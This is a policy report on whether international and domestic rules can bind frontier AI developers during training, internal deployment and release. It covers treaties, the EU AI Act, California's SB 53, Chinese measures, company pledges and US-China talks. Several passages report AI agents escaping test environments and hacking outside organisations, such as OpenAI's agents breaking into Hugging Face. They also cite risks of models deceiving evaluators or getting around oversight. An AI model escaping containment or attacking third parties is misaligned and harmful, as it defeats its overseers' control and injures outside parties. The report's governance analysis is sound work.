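# Joint International Rules on Frontier AI Training and Deployment: Can They Bind Every Major Developer?

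## What would it mean for rules to bind every major developer?

Joint international rules on frontier AI are proposed agreements in which states would commit to common requirements for how companies train and use frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A major developer is a company or state project able to train a model at or near that level. As of December 2026, no agreement in force binds all the major developers. Most of them are in the United States or China, whose governments each treat AI as a contest with the other.

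Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national law may fall short because AI's risks cross borders. People can use an AI product from another country, and an accident or malicious use can have effects abroad, so a state that regulates its own companies well still bears risk from companies elsewhere. Competition for the geopolitical gains from AI may also make governments reluctant to regulate at all. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of recent proposals, add that checking compliance will probably take cooperation between states because the hardware supply chain is global.

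### What the rules could apply to

Training is the stage at which a developer sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through computer chips. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. For the usual kind of language model there is a rough formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

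A token is a fragment of text. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to learn from it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the same figure.

Lawmakers use training compute as a threshold because a regulator can know it in advance. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Training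 OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally or internally. External deployment makes the model available to people outside the developer. In early September 2026, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a few organisations and then, over several days, to paying ChatGPT users and to businesses through its own and its partners' cloud services. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without release. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it voluntarily disclosed that its staff had already been using the model for programming, sales, customer support and content moderation.

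Some developers publish their models' parameters, a practice known as open weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and alter it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model in late November 2026. A company that only sells access can withdraw a model or add a safeguard after release, but Moonshot cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. Any rule about open weights therefore has to take effect before publication.

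### Who the major developers are

In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware reported these standings in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and placed OpenAI, Google and Meta between the two. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier more narrowly, as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

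Below the top two, the order changes within weeks. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh, behind two Chinese companies. In the summer, according to Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers*, Alibaba's newest model appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's flagship at the time. The table therefore includes the leaders and the companies close behind them, with September ranks from Artificial Analysis.

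| Developer | Host state | Models | Standing in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | First in September and in late November |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Second in September |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | Third in September |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | United States | Grok | Fourth in September |
| Google | United States; also United Kingdom, through Google DeepMind | Gemini | Seventh in September, ahead of the Chinese developers by late November |
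| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Fifth in September, best Chinese model in late November |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM | Sixth in September |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Near the top of global benchmarks in the summer |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Months behind the leaders, at very low prices |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Latest model ahead of some advanced Chinese models |

A host state is the state whose law applies most directly to a developer because its headquarters, staff or data centres are there. The United States and China are the main host states for ten developers, with Britain and France hosting a smaller share. Computing power is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Britain and Germany have large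 economies but no powerful frontier models of their own, apart from Britain's part in Google DeepMind. In the Korea Times article *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubts that any other country can build the very largest models.

Belfield expected in 2024 that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because only they could pay for frontier training. The American half of the table matches this expectation, but the Chinese half matches it less well. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which entered the field in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. The number of companies matters less for an agreement between states, because Beijing has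 authority over all the Chinese ones, but it would have far more companies to supervise than Washington.

How far Chinese developers trail is disputed, and estimates have moved in both directions. Epoch AI found that every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that China was behind by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put the lag of the leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By November Tom's Hardware thought that tighter American controls on chips and on the copying of model outputs might increase the lag to nine months. Part of the widening on the Intelligence Index came from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates it. Even nine months is a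 short time in diplomacy. If an agreement covered only today's three leaders, and other developers stayed as far behind as they are now, companies outside the agreement would have models as capable as the current best before the end of 2027.

### What "binding" means

Governments and companies can commit themselves in three ways, and the word "binding" has a different sense in each.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has consented to a treaty in force must carry it out in good faith, and a state that has not consented has no obligations under it. Signing is often not enough to establish consent. States usually consent by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. A state that then breaches the treaty violates international law. The other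 parties may demand a remedy or, if the breach is serious enough, suspend their own performance, but there may be no court with jurisdiction, and there is no international police force to compel compliance. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is such a treaty. Its obligations fall on states and apply to companies only through the host state's law.

Governments use political declarations to state shared aims without taking on legal duties. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China joined. A government that disregards a declaration may lose some trust but faces no legal claim. Because declarations are not legally binding, they are quick to negotiate and can bring in states that would refuse a treaty.

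A company's pledge applies directly to the people who train the model, whereas a treaty reaches them only through governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. But a company can usually rewrite its pledge unless a contract or a domestic law, such as one on deceptive statements, holds it to the original. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many international efforts so far depend on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles.

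### Participation, compliance and reach

A rule's legal form is a weak guide to whether it will be followed. States have broken treaties, and companies have kept promises that nobody could enforce. Whether rules bind every major developer depends on three separate tests.

*Participation* is the test of whether every state that hosts a major developer has joined. The number of signatures is a poor guide to this. An agreement with 150 members fails if either the United States or China stays out, while an agreement between those two alone would cover nine of the ten developers in the table. A complete membership also becomes incomplete if a company in a new country reaches the frontier.

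The test of *compliance* is whether members do what they agreed to do. For AI, the host state must pass and enforce a rule, and the developer must then follow it. A government could join in good faith but lack the inspectors to check its companies, or it could join in bad faith and run a secret project.

*Reach* is the test of whether the rule covers the activity that creates the danger. A rule can fail this test even if every state joins and every company complies. For example, in Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a fifth as much as GPT-4, yet it scored 145 on Epoch's capabilities index, where the original GPT-4 scored 126. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute of the Kimi model (Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative). A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover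 GPT-4 and Grok 4 but not Kimi K2 Thinking. The Kimi model isn't necessarily dangerous, but a fixed compute threshold is a poor proxy for capability once training methods improve. Belfield lists better algorithms among the developments that would undermine his own proposals.

Internal deployment is harder for rules to cover. If the duty to test a model begins at release, a developer can use an untested model on its own research for months without breaking any rule.

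A rule that does better on one test can do worse on another. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than existing laws do, in one case 10²¹ FLOP. A threshold that low would cover Kimi K2 Thinking, but it would also cover a great many models of no special concern and make joining more burdensome. Nearly every state can sign a vague rule, but almost nothing counts as a breach of it.

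### Restraint as a public good

Even a well-drafted rule needs states that want to keep it, and economics helps explain why they might not. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, because nobody can shut others out of it and one person's benefit leaves no less for the rest. If the United States holds back a model that could help someone design a pathogen, people in China and Brazil are safer too, and Washington cannot charge them for it. States may therefore free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without holding back themselves.

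Suppose that two states each choose whether to restrain their developers or to race. A state that restrains its developers produces a safety benefit *b* for both states but loses *c* in revenue and competitive position. The problem arises when *c* is greater than *b* but less than 2*b*, because each state then loses more than it gains from its own restraint, even though the combined benefit to both states exceeds that loss. The payoffs for *b* = 2 and *c* = 3 are as follows, with State A's first in each cell.

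| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If state B shows restraint, state A gets 1 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by showing restraint and 0 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0, when they could each have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint alone doesn't change these payoffs. An agreement has to change them by penalising racing or rewarding restraint, or give each state a reason to make its restraint depend on the other's.

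Reasoning similar to A's appears in real politics. According to Business Standard, in the summer of 2026 President Trump weighed extra safety controls on American models against the risk that the country would "come in second to China".

The dilemma depends on the assumed payoffs, however, and nobody has measured the real ones. If a government thought a reckless training run endangered its own population enough to make *b* larger than *c*, it would restrain its developers whatever the rival did. Restraint may also protect anyone only when both states exercise it, because one dangerous system is enough to do the harm. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each state, lone restraint is worth nothing, and the cost is still 3. If both states show restraint, each gets 1, and a state that defects gets 0, so neither has a reason to defect. But a state that restrains alone gets −3, so it will race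 if it doubts the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game, and an agreement in this situation mainly needs to let each side see what the other is doing. Ho and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, though they also expect monitoring across geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

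A rule that misses one capable developer may fail because that developer could build the dangerous system alone, and its progress would pressure the others to give up their restraint. Others argue that rules for the leaders alone would still delay the danger, since a developer months behind the frontier and short of chips adds little danger at first.

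## How does an agreement between states come to bind a company?

Because a treaty binds only states, each member would have to impose its duties on the developers under its jurisdiction. This takes several steps, and existing AI rules show how each can fail.

### From a treaty to a company

Suppose states negotiated an agreement that no developer may use a new frontier model internally until an outside body has tested it. Each state must first consent to be bound. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 are present. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new Senate majority at 56 to 44, so a treaty backed by every Democrat would still need eleven Republicans. A president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor can usually abandon it, and it cannot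 give regulators powers that Congress has not granted.

The state then needs a domestic law that specifies which developers have the duty and what they must do. American courts will not enforce many treaties against private parties until Congress passes such a law, and British courts take a similar view. To be enforceable, the law must also give some authority the right to see documents and test models, perhaps the right to enter a data centre, and the power to impose penalties large enough to matter to a company of Google's size.

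The Chemical Weapons Convention went through all of these steps. The United States ratified it in April 1997, and Congress passed the law that applied it to private chemical companies 18 months later, in October 1998. A developer nine months behind the frontier could match today's best models in half those 18 months.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding treaty on AI, but it leaves most of the steps between the treaty and a company to the states that join. The convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures to put it into effect (Council of Europe, 2024). According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), existing rules may be enough, and the measures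 may include non-binding guidance. A state could therefore ratify the convention without passing any new law.

The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose to take other measures.

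The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore excludes most frontier training. It may also exclude internal deployment, depending on whether a model that only the developer's staff can use counts as available. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

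The convention is not yet in force. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, in May 2026, and it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Even if the other four ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

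Signing has some legal effect, since under the Vienna Convention a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis appears in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules but have few obligations under them so far. Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay in ratifying. Ratification takes parliamentary and legal work at home, and it would start the Conference of the Parties, a forum that could not punish anyone but might gradually settle what members should expect of one another.

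The European Union passed its AI Act before it ratified the convention, and it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through that Act. Ratification therefore gave developers no new duties. Once the convention is in force, however, the EU would break international law if it weakened the Act so much that it no longer met the convention's principles.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to the domestic law that a treaty on frontier AI would need its members to have. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Moonshot therefore has the same duties as France's Mistral if it offers an equivalent model to European customers. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these developers with help from a panel of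 60 independent experts, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*.

Every such developer must document its model for regulators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control among these risks. Article 55 of the Act also requires these developers to document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes.

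These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

The Act binds developers strongly when they release a model. It also binds them to some extent during training, because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. It binds them much less when they deploy a model internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble indicates that a model is not on the market if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

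The first serious dispute over the Act concerns this exemption. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek attributes these attacks to a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which gave the model real internet access in what should have been a simulation. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but said they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

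In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking made the broader argument that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because the risks it covers include those from developing a model. But the provision applies to models on the market, and an experimental model may not be one. Another problem is that the Hugging Face attack took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

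The Commission received both companies' replies to its questions on 24 November and has not yet penalised either company. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. If the official's reading prevails, the Act will cover a model that escapes from a laboratory, but it will not apply to a dangerous model still inside one until something goes wrong.

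### American law

The United States, which hosts half of the ten developers listed earlier, has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The most important domestic rules come from California. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

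SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used an estimated 4% of the threshold. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

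California's SB 53 covers internal deployment more explicitly than the EU's law does. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. But SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and it gives no official the power to stop a training run or require a model to pass a test.

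In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it experimented with its models, and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The company had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

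California's two claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, general areas of law much older than AI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and injunctions. The penalties would be small unless the court counted very many violations. An injunction could matter more because it could set conditions on how OpenAI tests models before release. No court has ruled yet. The case suggests that a host state can regulate internal testing without a special AI law, but only after an incident and under a standard of care that nobody wrote down in advance.

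Congress is considering a more direct power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in summer 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also require audits and incident reports. It could supply both the domestic law and the authority needed to apply a treaty to companies. Its fate is uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it without the agreement of her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

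One dispute is whether the bill should override state law. The original version would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Two months later his administration called a Utah bill similar to SB 53 "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Only the federal government can make treaties for the United States, so to join an international agreement it would have to accept domestically the kind of duty it has been resisting in the states.

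### Chinese law

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. According to Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, some companies must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, and after launch they must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The Measures also cover the handling and labelling of training data, and regulators may inspect both the data and the algorithms.

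These duties apply only when a developer offers a service to the public. A developer that trains a model and uses it only for its own research has no duties under the Measures, even if the model is more capable than any on the Chinese market.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from TC260, a national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, comes much closer to the concerns behind a frontier treaty. It lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks, and it recommends that developers validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right of continuing access to training. TC260's practice guides on AI agents are not mandatory either.

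This difference between law and guidance may matter less in China than elsewhere, because a company that ignores official guidance still needs the same government's approval for its next public service. A foreign government would find it hard to know how closely Chinese developers follow the framework inside their laboratories. If China joined a treaty, it could quickly make parts of the framework mandatory, but the other parties would still need evidence that companies were complying.

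### What companies have promised

Voluntary pledges cover some of what the law leaves out. Seven of the ten developers in the earlier table made the Seoul commitments in 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, so it has considerable freedom to decide whether it has kept the second promise.

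Not all the companies fully kept their promise to publish frameworks. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and xAI had only a draft by then. When California passed SB 53 later that year, its legislature found that such frameworks had become standard practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It cited these gaps as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

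The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more closely tied to law. A developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the full code that year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it does in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have kept at least part of their commitment, since Commission officials told The Indian Express that both had reported their hacking incidents before making them public. The Commission now wants to establish whether they had assessed the risks properly beforehand.

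The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: technical monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. All the leading American developers signed, and the accord covers training, which most laws barely cover. But Trump called it only morally binding, and it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both claim to comply after audits of very different depth.

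Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He also calls for legislation, including limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Anthropic can adopt such limits alone but cannot impose them on other developers such as OpenAI or Moonshot.

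### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Competition law makes a direct agreement between the leading developers risky, even if it might look faster than a treaty. The Sherman Act in the United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU and China have comparable rules. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would have to wait longer for better products. A court could see that as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which courts treat with particular suspicion.

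A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Anyone injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage, so a company's lawyers have good reason to object even if the government does not plan to prosecute.

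EU law is more permissive. It allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction on competition is necessary and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least energy-efficient models. An AI safety agreement could make a similar case, but its main benefit would be a lower chance of a rare disaster, which is much harder to measure than savings on electricity bills.

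The risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. If they agree on common methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, they can still compete on everything else, but an agreed release date or compute ceiling would limit that competition. The regular meetings on standards under the White House Accord are therefore safer than an agreement to slow down would be. A company can also restrain itself alone, because the prohibition applies to agreements, but it then bears the whole burden while its rivals benefit without restraining themselves.

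Governments can remove the obstacle by granting an exemption or by imposing the limit by law. Companies in several markets might need exemptions from Washington, Brussels and Beijing at once. A legal limit works because rivals that each obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another. Developers therefore need governments for anything as strong as a shared pause, even when all of them want to cooperate.

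### Which developers the rules reach

The table compares the rules by developer and by stage, as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Force | Developers it reaches | Training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Any with a model on the EU market; risk duties mainly above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification and some risk duties | Largely exempt; disputed after an escape | Yes |
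| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | None directly | Mostly excluded | Unclear | Through national measures |
| California SB 53 | Law | Those above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework | Regular risk summaries | Public report |
| China's Interim Measures | Law | Any serving the public in mainland China | Data and algorithms | No | Yes; unclear for open weights |
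| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Chinese developers | Safety validation | Guidance only | Guidance only |
| Seoul commitments | Pledge | Seven of the ten | Company's own thresholds | No separate rule | Company's own thresholds |
| EU code of practice | Pledge linked to law | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral; xAI in part | As under the AI Act | As under the AI Act | As under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Pledge | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI | Monitoring and audit | No separate rule | Monitoring and audit |

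Every developer that sells widely is bound by some rule when it releases a model, but no single rule binds all ten developers during training or internal deployment. Three further gaps would remain even if every host state adopted a law like California's.

First, a company can relocate some of its staff and computing beyond a host state's reach. Lau and colleagues describe Chinese developers renting computing power on restricted American chips through data centres in other countries, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. Economists call it leakage when an activity moves to places the rules don't cover. The EU avoids part of the problem by regulating whoever sells in its market, which also gives distant developers a reason to comply, but this doesn't cover models that a developer never sells. Moving an entire frontier laboratory, however, would be slow and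 expensive while most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

State-run projects escape regulation because existing laws leave out much government activity. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, much as the Council of Europe convention does. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and China's Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public. A government could therefore pay a developer to build its armed forces a model that the developer could not lawfully sell. Domestic regulators are badly placed to punish their own government, so a treaty would have to bind state projects explicitly and give other states some way to check them.

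Open weights leave a regulatory gap after release. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork but not from the duties on large-scale risk, and SB 53 counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so both laws can apply on the day the weights are published. The strongest open-weight model comes from China, where, according to Zhao, releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a public service. Once people have downloaded the weights, safety depends on the safeguards in each product that uses them, and the companies selling those products may never have trained a model.

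## What have the United States, China and the countries between them agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had held several rounds of talks but had not agreed on any rule for how companies train or release frontier models. Both had stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each also leads a group of countries, but neither group regulates frontier training. The American-led group, Pax Silica, deals with the supply chains behind AI. The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) deals mainly with access to AI and common standards.

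### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

Biden and President Xi Jinping went further in Lima that November, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is the firmest commitment on AI between the two countries, but it is a political declaration with no means of verification. It also required little change from either side, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and it does not apply to what companies train.

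Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic declined to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. White House officials said before the trip that they would discuss such models. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but, as Tech Times pointed out, he gave no mechanism or timetable. Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI. Four months later, the agreement had produced little, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

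The dialogue began in late September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), although the Geneva talks took place two years earlier. Trump received Xi in Washington the same week. On the morning of the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, beside Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

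A notification channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could explain the accident before Beijing took it for an attack. But the channel would matter only after something had gone wrong, and it would not restrict any developer. In mid-November it was still not operating, and officials relied on contacting one another directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

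Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said the two sides would use the meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. The Chinese account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account also includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The leaders announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to set up minimum guardrails but doesn't describe them.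 On the same day, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC a day later that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered a single decision, but also much vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by approving each strike or merely by switching the system on. Neither government included it in a written statement after the talks.

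| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views, no agreement | Separate official accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Intention to hold a dialogue | Officials' remarks |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Start of a dialogue; American proposal for incident notification | Officials' remarks and announcements |
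| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI safety; AI to stay under human control | Written Chinese account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's remark |

### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country. By June 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories, including India, the Netherlands and Taiwan, according to a commentary in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

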